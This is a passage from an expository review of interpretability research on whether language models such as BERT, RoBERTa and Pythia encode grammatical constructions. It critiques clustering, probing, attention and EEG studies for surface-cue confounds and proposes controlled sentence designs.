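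For the special token, the constructions overlap heavily in the plots of layers 1 and 2 and form the clearest clusters in layers 4 and 5. The GDV is lowest in layer 4, at about −0.072, which is weak even compared with the −0.1 that Schilling and colleagues got for their hardest image set. At this score, two sentences with different constructions are on average only about 11% farther apart than two with the same construction. The clusters therefore overlap heavily in the full space, even if they look separate in a plot.

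The probes were again far more successful. Liu and Wu trained them on four fifths of the sentences and tested them on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set. From layer 2 on, accuracy was above 90% for every token they tested, and often above 95% for the verb and the special token. This is good evidence that the construction, or something correlated with it, is easy to decode from natural sentences too.

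Fiction removes the fixed templates and the artificial gap before the object in ditransitives. Taking all the sentences from one genre also prevents differences between, say, news and novels from separating the constructions. But Liu and Wu didn't match the sentences for length or vocabulary, and their search patterns guarantee some new cues:

- Every "way" sentence contains the word "way" after a possessive such as "his".
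- Every resultative has an adjective directly after a noun or pronoun.
- Caused-motion sentences have a preposition or adverb after the object.
- All 100 ditransitives from the American corpus have a pronoun directly after the verb.

A model could do very well on this set by encoding parts of speech and recognising one noun. That would take grammatical knowledge, which is more than counting words, but the model wouldn't need to connect a pattern with a meaning.

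The "way" construction forms the most compact and isolated cluster. It is the only one of the four with a fixed word, which could explain the cluster. The fixed word also makes it the least schematic of the four, although Liu and Wu see the cluster as evidence that it is a highly schematic pairing of form and meaning. Three of the six pairs of constructions include "way", so it may also account for much of the overall score, but Liu and Wu don't report separate GDVs for the pairs.

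The layer 1 probe results are also odd. Liu and Wu report that these probes perform at or near chance for all tokens, but their attention analysis treats "way" as the object of the "way" sentences. If the object probe did the same, it should have identified nearly all of those sentences from that one word. Guessing among the other three constructions would then have brought its accuracy to about 50%, rather than the 25% expected by chance.

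In Liu and Wu's plots, the ditransitives sometimes split into smaller groups in layers 4 to 6. Liu and Wu first suggest that these groups could reflect classes of verbs, but later write as if they had found one group for verbs like "give" and another for verbs like "tell". They made the plots with t-SNE, which can produce such groups even when they aren't in the data. If the groups are real, they would be evidence that BERT encodes kinds of ditransitive as well as the general pattern, but they would also confirm that verbs help shape the clusters.

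### Attention to the object

Both BERT studies also examined attention weights. Each layer of BERT has 12 attention heads, and each head calculates how much every token should draw on every other token. For each head, the researchers added up the weight a token received from the others and compared two constructions at a time with the Fisher discriminant ratio:

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

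Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average weights in the two constructions, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances. The ratio is high when the averages differ by a lot compared with the spread within each construction.

In both studies, the ratio was highest for the object, second highest for the verb, and low for the subject and the special token. With the fiction sentences, the ratios were highest in layers 4 to 7. Liu and Wu conclude that BERT distinguishes constructions mainly by the relation between the verb and its object.

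A simpler possible explanation is that a word's ratio rises with how much its neighbours vary between constructions. Some of BERT's heads put most of their weight on the next or previous token, so the weight a word receives depends partly on its neighbours. In the GPT-4 sentences, the subject always stands between a determiner and a verb. The verb always follows the subject, but either a determiner or a noun can come after it. The object can have a determiner or a noun before it, and a preposition or the end of the sentence after it. Of these three words, both studies found the highest ratio for the object and the lowest for the subject, as this explanation predicts. The first determiner doesn't fit as well, because it came third in the study by Ramezani and colleagues although its neighbours are always the same.

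A high ratio also doesn't show that BERT uses the attention difference to distinguish constructions. The difference could just as well result from the sentences' different structures.

### Verbs with particles

*Analysis and visualisation of linguistic structures in neural language models* (Kissane, Schilling and Krauss, 2026) examines smaller constructions, such as "agree on", "come back" and "give up", across the layers of BERT and of CxG-BERT, a variant designed to take account of constructions. The sentences it uses come from the British National Corpus, so they avoid the problems of generated text.

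Grouping sentences by word combination is easier than grouping them by argument structure, because the words define the group. All sentences with "give up" share "up" and some form of "give", so their vectors could lie close together even if BERT hasn't stored the combination as a unit.

In *Probing Internal Representations of Multi-Word Verbs in Large Language Models*, Kissane, Schilling and Krauss (2025) trained probes to tell phrasal verbs like "give up" from prepositional verbs like "look at", using both single words and whole sentences. Their results suggest that the distinction is clearest in BERT's middle layers. Each category contains many verbs, so no single word defines it, but a probe could still rely on the second word if "up" is mostly phrasal and "at" mostly prepositional. Pairs such as "she ran up a bill" and "she ran up a hill" would be a better test, since only the first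 contains a phrasal verb.

### Why the layer profiles disagree

The choice of token explains much of the disagreement about where constructions separate. The special token's starting vector is the same for every sentence, so any clustering must come from information the layers add. Verbs differ between constructions, so their vectors cluster somewhat even before the first layer. An object such as "cake" can appear in several constructions, so its vector can reflect the construction only after the layers add context. There may be no single layer at which BERT separates constructions.

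The test sentences probably also affect where the peak falls. Word count and a determiner in a fixed place are simple cues, and the special token could encode them in the first layer or two. In fiction, a model has to find the verb and its object among many other words, which may take more layers. That would explain why the peak moves from layer 2 to layer 4. But the two studies also used different sets of constructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of natural text.

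The result also depends on the measure, since a probe can succeed where the GDV is weak. When the special token's GDV gets worse in layers 5 to 7 of BERT, its vectors may still encode the construction but vary more with something else, such as topic. The peak is therefore best understood as the layer where the construction and its cues account for the largest share of the differences between sentences, rather than the layer where the construction is identified.

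Liu and Wu attribute part of the disagreement to architecture. BERT peaks early, while the LSTM peaks in its last hidden layer, which they explain by the LSTM's word-by-word processing. This comparison is very weak evidence about architecture. The LSTM had only two layers, so its peak had to be in either the first or the last. It also learned only from the 2,000 test sentences, whereas BERT had already learned from a huge amount of ordinary text.

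We also can't tell from these profiles whether Li and colleagues chose a bad layer for the sorting experiment. They averaged RoBERTa's vectors over all the tokens, and neither BERT study measured averaged vectors.

### Listeners' brain activity

Ramezani and colleagues hope to use language models to understand the brain, but in the LSTM paper they caution that an LSTM's gates don't correspond to known processes in neurons. Ramezani, Kinfe and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Convergent Representations of Linguistic Constructions in Human and Artificial Neural Systems*. They tested predictions from the model studies using electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, while ten native English speakers listened to sentences. Differences between constructions appeared mainly towards the end of the sentences, and most clearly in the alpha band (roughly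 8 to 12 cycles per second).

Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss (2025) described the EEG work in more detail in an earlier conference report, *Neural Signatures of Argument Structure Constructions*. They played 200 sentences written by GPT-4, 50 per construction, to 12 native speakers and recorded EEG with 64 electrodes. They summarised the signal during the subject, verb and object with statistics such as its peak, then compared each pair of constructions. They found no significant differences at the subject, a few at the verb and the most at the object.

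They also trained a classifier to identify the construction from the EEG signal. It was right 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On 200 sentences, that's about 60 correct answers instead of 50. The 30% may be optimistic, because they chose the classifier's two features after those had shown promise in capturing differences between constructions. If they judged this on the same recordings, the choice would have biased the accuracy upward.

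The classifier was best at telling ditransitives from resultatives, and poor at telling caused-motion sentences from resultatives and transitives from ditransitives. The position of the object explains all three results. In the templates, the object is the last word of every transitive and ditransitive sentence, while a preposition follows it in caused-motion and resultative sentences. The last word of a spoken sentence usually sounds different because speakers lengthen it and let their pitch fall, and silence follows. The classifier may therefore have been detecting whether the sentence ended at the object. Meaning could also explain part of the pattern, since Goldberg considers the caused-motion and resultative constructions closely related.

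Ramezani and colleagues see a parallel between listeners and BERT in the importance of the object, but in the BERT study it was attention to the object that varied most between constructions. They considered the verb's hidden states the most distinctive. At the subject, the listeners' signals didn't differ between constructions, whereas BERT's hidden states were enough to identify the construction over 90% of the time. This is unsurprising, because BERT has access to the whole sentence at once, while a listener hears it word by word.

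The LSTM is a fairer comparison because it also receives the words in order. But any system that receives words in order, even a program that only counts them, can't distinguish constructions until it reaches the words that differ between them. The timing of the effect therefore can't show that brains and models represent constructions in the same way. Both may be responding to the same cues. The 2026 study has this problem too if its sentences follow the same templates.

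For better evidence, *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) recommends comparing constructions that have similar forms but different functions with constructions that have different forms but similar functions. "Sam baked Pat a cake" and "Sam called Pat a fool" would be a good first example of similar forms with different functions, because they also match in length and both end with a noun phrase after "Pat".

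## Telling a construction apart from its words and surface form

Few clustering experiments use sentences as closely matched as "Sam baked Pat a cake" and "Sam called Pat a fool". In most, each construction has its own typical words and surface form. Researchers can improve on that by changing the words within a single construction, or by changing the construction while keeping the words and surface form as similar as possible.

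### What travels with a construction

At least six things tend to vary along with the construction. Each has a design that removes it, but every design leaves something behind:

| Cue | Design that removes it | What the design leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | Put every verb in every construction | Different senses of the same verb |
| Typical nouns | Use different nouns in training and test sentences | Kinds of noun, such as times or body parts |
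| Preposition | Hide it, or use the same one in both classes | The words around it |
| Length | Match word counts, or add adverbs to both classes | Which kind of word comes where |
| Position in the sentence | Put introductory phrases of varying length first | Order relative to the verb |
| Topic | Build both classes from the same words | Word order |

Researchers usually need several of these controls at once. Giving two sentences the same part-of-speech sequence, as Acevedo and colleagues did, controls for length and position but not vocabulary. The BERT data used fixed templates, so length and position perfectly predicted the construction.

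Testing a probe on new nouns does not fully separate a construction from its words. Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, studied the pattern in "day to day" and "face to face", where the same noun appears on both sides of "to". They compared it with look-alikes such as "sticking plastic to plastic", where "to" belongs with the verb. They trained linear probes on BERT's hidden state for "to", with no noun shared between the training and test sentences. By layer 5 the probe was over 90% accurate, but a probe given only the noun's context-free GloVe vector reached about 68%. The construction favours times and body parts, so a probe trained on "day" has a good chance of classifying "week" correctly. Only the accuracy above 68% is evidence that BERT's use of context adds information.

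Scivetti and Schneider also tested the trained probe on scrambled versions such as "go to room room". The probe often still classified them as the construction in layers 1 to 3 and was best at rejecting them in layer 9, so the early layers seem to reflect the words more than their order.

Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026), in *'Layer su Layer'*, tested the role of the preposition in the Italian version of the same pattern. When they replaced the preposition with a placeholder for an unknown word, the probes did about as well as before. They then trained probes to tell the pattern's meanings apart in sentences with "a" (at, to) and "su" (on), and tested them on 100 sentences with "per" (by) and "dopo" (after). Accuracy approached 90% in the last layers, while probes on context-free word vectors did much worse. This is a good design, but all 100 test sentences had the same meaning, one thing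 following another, so a probe biased towards that meaning would also have scored well.

A probe's results also depend on which look-alikes it is trained against. When Gorzoni and colleagues trained a probe only against accidental look-alikes, it made more mistakes on other real constructions, such as the Italian for "from agency to agency". It may have learned to separate constructions in general from chance sequences, rather than to recognise this particular construction.

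Adding adverbs can lengthen a sentence without changing its construction, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves" (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*). An adverb between the subject and the verb separates them and shifts every later word, while an adverb at the end of the sentence leaves the other words where they were.

### Random words in a fixed pattern

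Li and colleagues' second experiment uses nonsense sentences to remove the verb and noun cues more thoroughly. They adapted it from a 2013 study by Johnson and Goldberg, in which people read a sentence like "He daxed her the norp" and then decided whether a string of letters was a word. People recognised "gave" faster after a ditransitive sentence like this one, even though it had no meaningful verb or noun.

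A model has never encountered "daxed", so Li and colleagues filled the patterns with random real words instead. They generated 5,000 sentences for each of four constructions. The removal construction, in which someone takes something from someone, replaced the transitive. Each construction had a frequent and a rarer verb with a matching meaning:

| Construction | Example | Frequent verb | Rarer verb |
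|---|---|---|---|
| Ditransitive | She traded her the epicenter | gave | handed |
| Resultative | He cut it seasonal | made | turned |
| Caused-motion | He registered it on the diamond | put | placed |
| Removal | He declined it from her | took | removed |

They computed a reference vector for "gave" by averaging its hidden states in RoBERTa's second-to-last layer over its occurrences in four million words of British text, and did the same for the other verbs. Then they measured the Euclidean distance from the verb in each nonsense sentence, such as "traded", to the reference vectors.

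Among the frequent reference verbs, the one that matched the construction was nearest on average for all four constructions. For example, "traded" and the other random verbs were closest to "gave" in ditransitives and to "made" in resultatives. A different verb came first each time, so the result can't be due to one reference verb lying near everything. The match was less reliable with the rarer reference verbs, but the right verb was always first or second. Standardizing the vectors made little difference.

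Every random verb was equally likely to appear in every construction, so the verbs can't explain the result. The small words around them can, because only the caused-motion sentences contain "on" and only the removal sentences contain "from". Li and colleagues reply that the ditransitive and resultative have no such distinctive word and still match the right verb. But in the ditransitives, the verb is always followed by "him" or "her", and in the resultatives, by "it" and an adjective. RoBERTa's hidden state for a verb also reflects the words next to it.

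Li and colleagues concede a more serious version of this problem. The reference vector for "gave" comes from ordinary sentences, and by one estimate they cite, about 87% of uses of "give" are ditransitive. The vector may therefore encode both the meaning of transfer and the fact that two noun phrases usually follow the verb. "Traded" in "She traded her the epicenter" is also followed by two noun phrases. Its vector could lie close to the one for "gave" for that reason alone, even if it encoded nothing about transfer.

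Johnson and Goldberg's original study had a condition that might have helped, with verbs such as "transferred" that are related in meaning to the construction but not strongly associated with it. If "traded" were also closer to "transferred" than to the competing verbs, shared syntax would explain the result much less well. Li and colleagues left this condition out because one of its four verbs, "ousted", is very rare. They suggest that later work ask a model whether the sentence implies that someone received something. In a more recent benchmark, *CxMP* (2026), models' scores on the meanings of constructions drop markedly when pseudowords replace the real words, which gives some reason for doubt.

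### Same shape, different causes

The nonsense sentences vary the words and keep each pattern fixed. Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right*, did roughly the reverse, with three constructions that share the sequence "so", adjective, "that", clause:

- Excess: "It was so big that it fell over." The size caused the fall.
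- Emotion: "I was so happy that I was freed." Being freed caused the happiness.
- Certainty: "I was so certain that I saw you." Neither caused the other.

Zhou and colleagues collected 323 sentences with 212 different adjectives from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews. For 111 of the adjectives, they found a pair of sentences, one expressing excess and the other emotion or certainty. These pairs control for the adjective much better than three separate lists would have. The other 101 adjectives, such as "big", work only in the excess construction.

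They trained simple classifiers on final-layer vectors from Llama 2 and on sentence vectors from an OpenAI model, always testing on adjectives absent from training. Guessing would give 50%. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, list the accuracies:

| Contrast | OpenAI sentence vector | Llama 2, average of tokens | Llama 2, adjective only |
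|---|---|---|---|
| Excess or certainty | 79.3% | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| Excess or emotion | 78.8% | 86.5% | 68.0% |
| Certainty or emotion | 77.1% | 71.7% | 84.3% |

For the first two contrasts, the sentence vectors beat a baseline that used only word counts, while the adjective vectors did not. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the models encode causality, but not necessarily in the adjective.

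The weak adjective results have a simpler explanation. Llama 2 processes text from left to right, so "I was so happy that I cried" and "I was so happy that I was freed" give the same vector at "happy". That vector can't reveal which construction is coming, however well Llama 2 distinguishes the two. The 68% must come from the adjective itself or from earlier words, for example if "he became so frustrated" precedes the excess construction more often than "I am so frustrated" does. So the sentences contain some surface cues, although Zhou and colleagues say there are none.

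The adjective is most useful for telling certainty from emotion, but that contrast is also where it is least informative about constructions, because "certain" and "happy" differ in any sentence. Testing on new adjectives doesn't prevent this, for the same reason that testing on "week" didn't help much after training on "day". Rozner and colleagues also ask whether the classifier found the construction or only the class of adjective.

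Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 about the sentences directly. "I was so happy that I was freed" implies "I was happy that I was freed", but "I was so happy that I cried" doesn't imply "I was happy that I cried", because the latter means that the crying caused the happiness. The models were right about 90% of the time on emotion and certainty sentences but under 10% of the time on excess sentences, because they nearly always said the implication held. When asked whether the first part caused the second, GPT-4 was right for 84% of the excess sentences with paired adjectives and 9% of the emotion sentences, mostly because it tended to answer yes to both. These models are several generations old, so the failures may not apply to current ones.

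Rozner and colleagues got a much clearer separation from RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, without training a classifier. They relied on the fact that the excess construction needs the word "so". "It was so big that it fell over" becomes ungrammatical without it, but "I was so happy that I was freed" does not. They hid "so" in each sentence and recorded RoBERTa's probability for it. A cut-off of 0.78 correctly separated excess from the other two constructions in 272 of 277 sentences (98.2%), and any cut-off between 0.6 and 0.9 worked almost as well.

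They had first corrected the data, judging three of the 11 apparent errors to be mislabelled and three to be invalid. Rechecking only the apparent errors favours the method, but even with all 11 counted as errors, accuracy would be about 96%. They also built 31 sentences with more than one "that", such as "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom". In every one, "so" had its strongest statistical tie to the "that" introducing the result.

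The lower accuracies in the table therefore don't show that language models in general miss the distinction, since averaging the tokens or training on too few sentences could easily have obscured it. RoBERTa's predictions are evidence that it tracks where "so" is required, which is part of the construction's form, but it could do that without representing which event caused which. People also use the meaning of the last clause to tell "that I cried" from "that I was freed", so no version of this test can hold that meaning constant.

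### Same dependency tree, different structure

Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, found a pair of sentence types that match even more closely on the surface. In "They wanted to annoy him", the same people do the wanting and the annoying. In "They seemed to annoy him", they only do the annoying, and "seemed" applies to the whole situation.

A dependency parse, which links each word to the word it depends on, has the same shape for both sentences. Generative syntax, the tradition that began with Noam Chomsky, gives them different structures. On a common analysis, the clause after "wanted" has an extra unspoken layer that the clause after "seemed" lacks, and this puts the clause's words further from "they" in the tree.

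Kennedy measured this with a structural probe, a tool that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. It learns a matrix $B$ that transforms the hidden states so that the squared distance between two words,

$$d_B(i,j)=\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2,$$

comes as close as possible to the number of links between them in the dependency tree. The tree is the same for "wanted" and "seemed", so the probe's training gives it no reason to separate them. If the distances still differ, something else in the hidden states must be responsible.

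The data consisted of 33,120 sentences made from six verbs like "want", six like "seem", and a shared stock of subjects, embedded verbs and objects. Kennedy used eight models: two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The averages below leave out cases where the probe got the relevant links wrong:

| Pair of words | Links in the tree | Average distance with "want" verbs | Average distance with "seem" verbs |
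|---|---|---|---|
| they – annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| they – to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they – him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy – him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The first three distances are significantly longer with "want", as the theory predicts. The last pair is a control, because both words are inside the clause and the extra layer shouldn't affect the distance between them.

Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes tend to link words that are close together, and that a distance of three words between a subject and its verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. This bias does not distort a dependency-probe comparison of "wanted" and "seemed", because each is one word and the bias affects both conditions equally.

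When Kennedy analysed the eight models one at a time, the difference for "to" was significant in only two. This is odd, because if an extra layer separates "they" from the whole clause, it should separate "they" from "to" as well. Kennedy suggests that "to" behaves differently because it has almost no meaning of its own. That seems to favour a rival explanation, that the distances reflect how meanings combine rather than the size of a clause.

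The main remaining confound is the verb, since no verb appears in both conditions and "want" needs a subject with a mind while "seem" doesn't. Kennedy accepts that meaning may contribute, including the extra role that "want" gives its subject, and argues that nobody should expect to separate syntax from meaning completely. This is reasonable, but it means the experiment can't show that the models encode the particular tree that generative syntax proposes. A verb such as "threaten" would allow a closer comparison because it can appear in both conditions. In "The lawyer threatened to ruin the party" the lawyer makes a threat, whereas in "The storm threatened to ruin the party" nobody does. However, the subject noun would then have to differ between conditions.

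Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, extended the approach to 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used 1,000 sets of three questions, such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The embedded subject and verb ("him" and "eat", or "he" and "ate") are one link apart in all three. In all 13 models, the probe distance between them was longer in the second question and shorter in the third than in the first. If distance simply grew with the size of the clause, it would not change in both directions.

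Surface cues might explain these results. In the second question, "to" separates the two words, and a probe biased towards neighbouring words would place them further apart. In the third, "he" is clearly a subject, while "him" usually isn't. Chen and Chin address this in two ways. First, they kept the main verb the same and changed only the type of clause. The difference between "to eat" and "ate" clauses remained in every model, so the main verb's meaning isn't the cause. Second, they replaced the main verb's hidden state with one from another sentence and left the rest of the text unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, this moved two of the probe distances in opposite directions, as their theory predicts. Neither "to" nor "him" could have caused that change, but five models didn't show it, so it is hard to call the effect general.

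"John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave" differ only in the first verb, but Mary is the one to leave in the first sentence and John in the second. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found that probes could often recover who leaves even when the model answered wrongly.

### Same words, different roles

Swapping two nouns in a sentence holds its vocabulary, length and topic constant. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) uses such swaps to test how BERT and GPT-2 distinguish subjects from objects. The subject of "The chef chopped the onion" is easy to identify because chefs chop things and onions don't. In "The onion chopped the chef", only word order shows that the onion is doing the chopping.

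The researchers trained probes on the hidden states of 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns from ordinary sentences. The probes had a small hidden layer, so they could learn nonlinear boundaries. The researchers then split the test nouns by whether a probe could correctly predict a noun's role from the word alone.

Accuracy was high at every layer for typical nouns, but for untypical ones it was poor in the early layers and became good only after the middle of the network. Typical nouns are so common that an average over all nouns would also have been high at every layer, suggesting that BERT represents grammatical roles from the first layer.

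In the higher layers, the same probes classified the nouns correctly both before and after the subject and object swapped places. "Onion" therefore has a different hidden state as a subject than as an object, and word order must be the reason, since the two sentences contain the same words.

A model might do this by encoding only whether a noun comes early or late. Papadimitriou and colleagues checked by training and testing probes on sentences whose words they had scrambled locally, moving none by more than two places. Early nouns stayed early, but the probes did no better than chance on untypical nouns, so rough position is not enough. Order relative to the verb might be enough, because in the swapped sentences the subject always comes before the verb and the object after it.

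Passives are a stronger test of roles because they reverse that order. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with their passives ("The author was saved by the lawyer"), which describe the same event, and with swapped versions ("The author saved the lawyer"), which describe a different one. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the swapped version was more similar to the original than the passive was, although the 117 people who rated the pairs thought the passive was more similar.

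Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' sentence vectors more than roles do. But the swapped version also has the same words and length as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". A simple word count would produce the same ranking, so the comparison can't separate the effects of syntax and vocabulary.

Their second experiment is better controlled. They noticed that a classifier could detect matching roles by checking whether the nouns had changed places and whether only one sentence contained "by". To prevent this, they wrote 1,200 sentences about giving in 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They trained linear classifiers on sentence pairs from ten structures, tested them on the other two, and repeated this for all 66 ways of choosing the two.

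Accuracy on the hidden states was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, but one of BERT's attention heads reached 79%. Denning and colleagues found that BERT computes who did what to whom, but that this has little influence on the sentence vector. In a clustering analysis, two sentences can therefore be close together because of their form even when they describe opposite events.

### Eight sentences

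A small set of sentences can combine several of these controls by crossing two verbs, two constructions and two lengths. In the ditransitive sentences, someone gets something for Pat. The others follow a pattern that means roughly "X says or judges that Y is Z", where Y is Pat.

| | Verb | Construction | Words | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | call | Ditransitive | 5 | Sam called Pat a taxi |
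| 2 | call | Describing | 5 | Sam called Pat a coward |
| 3 | find | Ditransitive | 5 | Sam found Pat a chair |
| 4 | find | Describing | 5 | Sam found Pat a nuisance |
| 5 | call | Ditransitive | 7 | Sam called Pat a cab last night |
| 6 | call | Describing | 7 | Sam called Pat a genius last night |
| 7 | find | Ditransitive | 7 | Sam found Pat a towel last night |
| 8 | find | Describing | 7 | Sam found Pat a bore last night |

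All eight sentences begin with a name, a verb, another name, "a" and a noun, so part of speech and position don't distinguish the constructions. None of the sentences contains a preposition. The noun after "a" is different in each, so no two are close just because they share that noun.

| Compare | What changes, besides the noun |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Construction |
| 1 and 3 | Verb |
| 1 and 5 | Length |
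| 1 and 7 | Verb and length |

The most useful comparison is between sentence 1's distance to sentence 7, which shares only its construction, and its distance to sentence 2, which shares its verb and length. If each sentence is represented just by its word counts, sentence 7 is √6 (about 2.4) away and sentence 2 is √2 (about 1.4) away, so sentence 2 is closer. If sentence 7 is closer in a model's vectors, neither the verb nor the length can be the reason. The set has four pairs of each kind, and a real experiment would need many more sets.

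In a left-to-right model such as Pythia, "last night" affects the measured vector only if the researcher uses the last token or an average over tokens. The construction and verb tables are slightly negatively correlated in this design (−1/6), so an RSA study would still need the partial correlation.

The two constructions still use different kinds of noun. Taxis, chairs, cabs and towels are things Pat can use, while cowards, nuisances, geniuses and bores are people. A model that encoded only this difference would separate the two constructions perfectly in these eight sentences. A researcher can estimate how much the nouns contribute by putting them in a neutral sentence, such as "Sam mentioned a taxi" and "Sam mentioned a coward", and measuring how far apart the two groups are.

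Removing the noun's cue altogether would require a noun that fits both constructions. "Sam called Pat a doctor" can mean that Sam phoned a doctor for Pat or that Sam said Pat was a doctor. But both readings have the same hidden states, so the distance between them is zero. An earlier sentence such as "Pat had a fever" could separate them, but that sentence would then be the cue.

"Call" also changes sense, from "summon" in sentence 1 to "describe as" in sentence 2, and a lexicalist would count these as two verbs. Constructions that keep the verb's sense have to differ in form instead. "Pat threw Linda the keys" and "Pat threw the keys upstairs" both involve ordinary throwing, have five words and contain no preposition, but only the second has a word for a path. English marks caused motion with some expression of a path, so choosing different sentences cannot remove that cue.

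A researcher can still change the cue between training and testing. If a probe trained to recognise caused motion from phrases like "onto the roof" also recognises it in "upstairs", then no particular preposition explains its success. The probe could instead be detecting that both expressions describe a path.

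## Separation by degree: the two ways of saying who gave what to whom

English has two common ways to describe giving. "She gave the boy the book" is a ditransitive, and "she gave the book to the boy" is a prepositional dative. Linguists call the choice between them the dative alternation. The two versions can share the same verb and noun phrases and differ only in word order and the word "to", so they are much more alike than most of the constructions in clustering experiments.

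The recipient in a ditransitive is usually a person already under discussion, so it tends to be a pronoun or a short phrase, while the thing given is more often new and its phrase can be longer. In *Predicting the Dative Alternation*, Bresnan, Cueni and colleagues used such factors in a statistical model that correctly predicted whether people in telephone conversations chose the ditransitive or the version with "to" 94% of the time. Speakers also tend to avoid the ditransitive with some verbs whose meanings seem to suit it, such as "explain", "donate" and "transfer".

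Goldberg's *Usage-based constructionist approaches and large language models* (2024) describes knowledge of language as dynamic and based on use. If so, belonging to a construction should be a matter of degree: some sentences are excellent ditransitives, while others fit either construction about equally well. Rakshit and Goldberg accordingly predicted that the best examples of the two constructions would lie farthest apart in a language model's hidden states.

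### Five thousand rated pairs

Their sentences come from DAIS (Dative Alternation and Information Structure), a dataset that Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues built for *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models* (2020). It combines 200 verbs with five kinds of recipient, from "him" to "a man from work", and five things to give for each verb. This makes 5,000 pairs of sentences, one ditransitive and one prepositional. According to a standard classification, half the verbs allow both forms and half allow only the prepositional one. Using a slider, 1,011 people marked which sentence they preferred and how strongly, and each pair got about ten ratings.

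The ratings did not support the two classes, because verbs were spread along a continuum and the classes overlapped substantially. The order of the verbs was very reliable, with a correlation of 0.95 between random halves of the data. Recipient length had a large effect. Replacing a pronoun with a phrase like "the man from work" shifted ratings towards the prepositional version about four times as much as replacing "the man" with "a man". People even rated ditransitives that paired a supposedly impossible verb with a pronoun recipient above those that paired a permitted verb with a long, indefinite recipient.

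Graded ratings don't require a graded grammar, however. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that several yes-or-no factors could together produce a smooth scale, as could differences between people.

### Distance follows preference

Rakshit and Goldberg sorted the preferred sentence from each pair into five tiers by how strongly people preferred it. Tier 1 contains the 10% with the strongest preferences, and tier 5 contains the 10% closest to the middle of the slider. Each tier has equal numbers of ditransitives and prepositional datives. The ditransitives include "Maria asked him some questions" in tier 1 and "Michael took the woman the blanket" in tier 5.

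They ran the sentences through Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, and measured the separation between the two constructions with energy distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence. They kept 150 principal components, which preserved 88% of the variance.

At nearly every layer, separation was greatest in tier 1 and decreased with each tier through tier 5. In a two-dimensional plot, the tier 1 sentences form two distinct regions and the tier 5 sentences intermingle, although every sentence is clearly one construction or the other. The ordering also held across the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so it is not peculiar to one model. This agreement does not rule out a problem with the sentences, which would affect all the models alike.

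In tier 1 the divergence came close to 0.6, out of a maximum of about 0.69. This overstates the separation, because the measure is biased upwards when there are many anchors and few sentences. If tier 1 has 250 sentences per construction (10% of 5,000, split in half), two random samples of that size from one evenly spread distribution would have a divergence of about 0.54 with 1,000 anchors. Real sentences cluster around fewer anchors, so the true baseline is probably lower. The ordering of the tiers is better evidence than the 0.6, since tiers of equal size should have a similar bias.

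The two measures changed differently from layer to layer. The divergence rose sharply and stayed high, while the energy distance dipped slightly in the middle layers and then rose sharply. This could be partly because the divergence has little room to rise once the two groups share few anchors, whereas the energy distance keeps growing as the groups move apart. That wouldn't explain the dip, and Rakshit and Goldberg leave explaining the difference to future work. They take the measures' agreement about the tiers as a sign that the result doesn't depend on one measure. This is reasonable, but both measures use the same vectors of the same sentences.

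### The words change too

Rakshit and Goldberg conclude that language models learn "meaning-infused" representations of constructions, which are graded in the way the usage-based approach predicts. The main difficulty is that the tiers differ in their words as well as in how well each sentence suits its construction.

Because only the preferred version of each pair went into a tier, the ditransitives and prepositional datives in tier 1 come from different pairs. The ditransitives come from combinations of verb and recipient that strongly favour the ditransitive, and the prepositional datives from combinations that strongly favour the prepositional dative. The two groups therefore probably share few verbs and probably differ in length, since pronoun recipients favour the ditransitive and long recipients the prepositional dative. In tier 5, neither group's words favour either construction,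 so the vocabulary should be much more alike. Rakshit and Goldberg's examples show part of this difference between tiers. They give one ditransitive for each tier, and only those for tiers 1 and 2 have pronoun recipients.

The verbs and recipients could explain the ordering. The word "to" can't by itself, because the prepositional datives in every tier contain it. Suppose a sentence's position on a line is the sum of two parts, one for its words and one for its construction. The construction part is +0.5 for a ditransitive and −0.5 for a prepositional dative, however well the sentence's words suit the construction. The word part is +2 for words that strongly favour the ditransitive, −2 for words that strongly favour the prepositional dative, and 0 for neutral words.

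| Tier | Ditransitives | Prepositional datives | Gap between the groups | Gap between two versions of one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between the groups is five times as large in tier 1, although this imaginary model has no graded representation of either construction. Encoding the words is enough to produce the difference.

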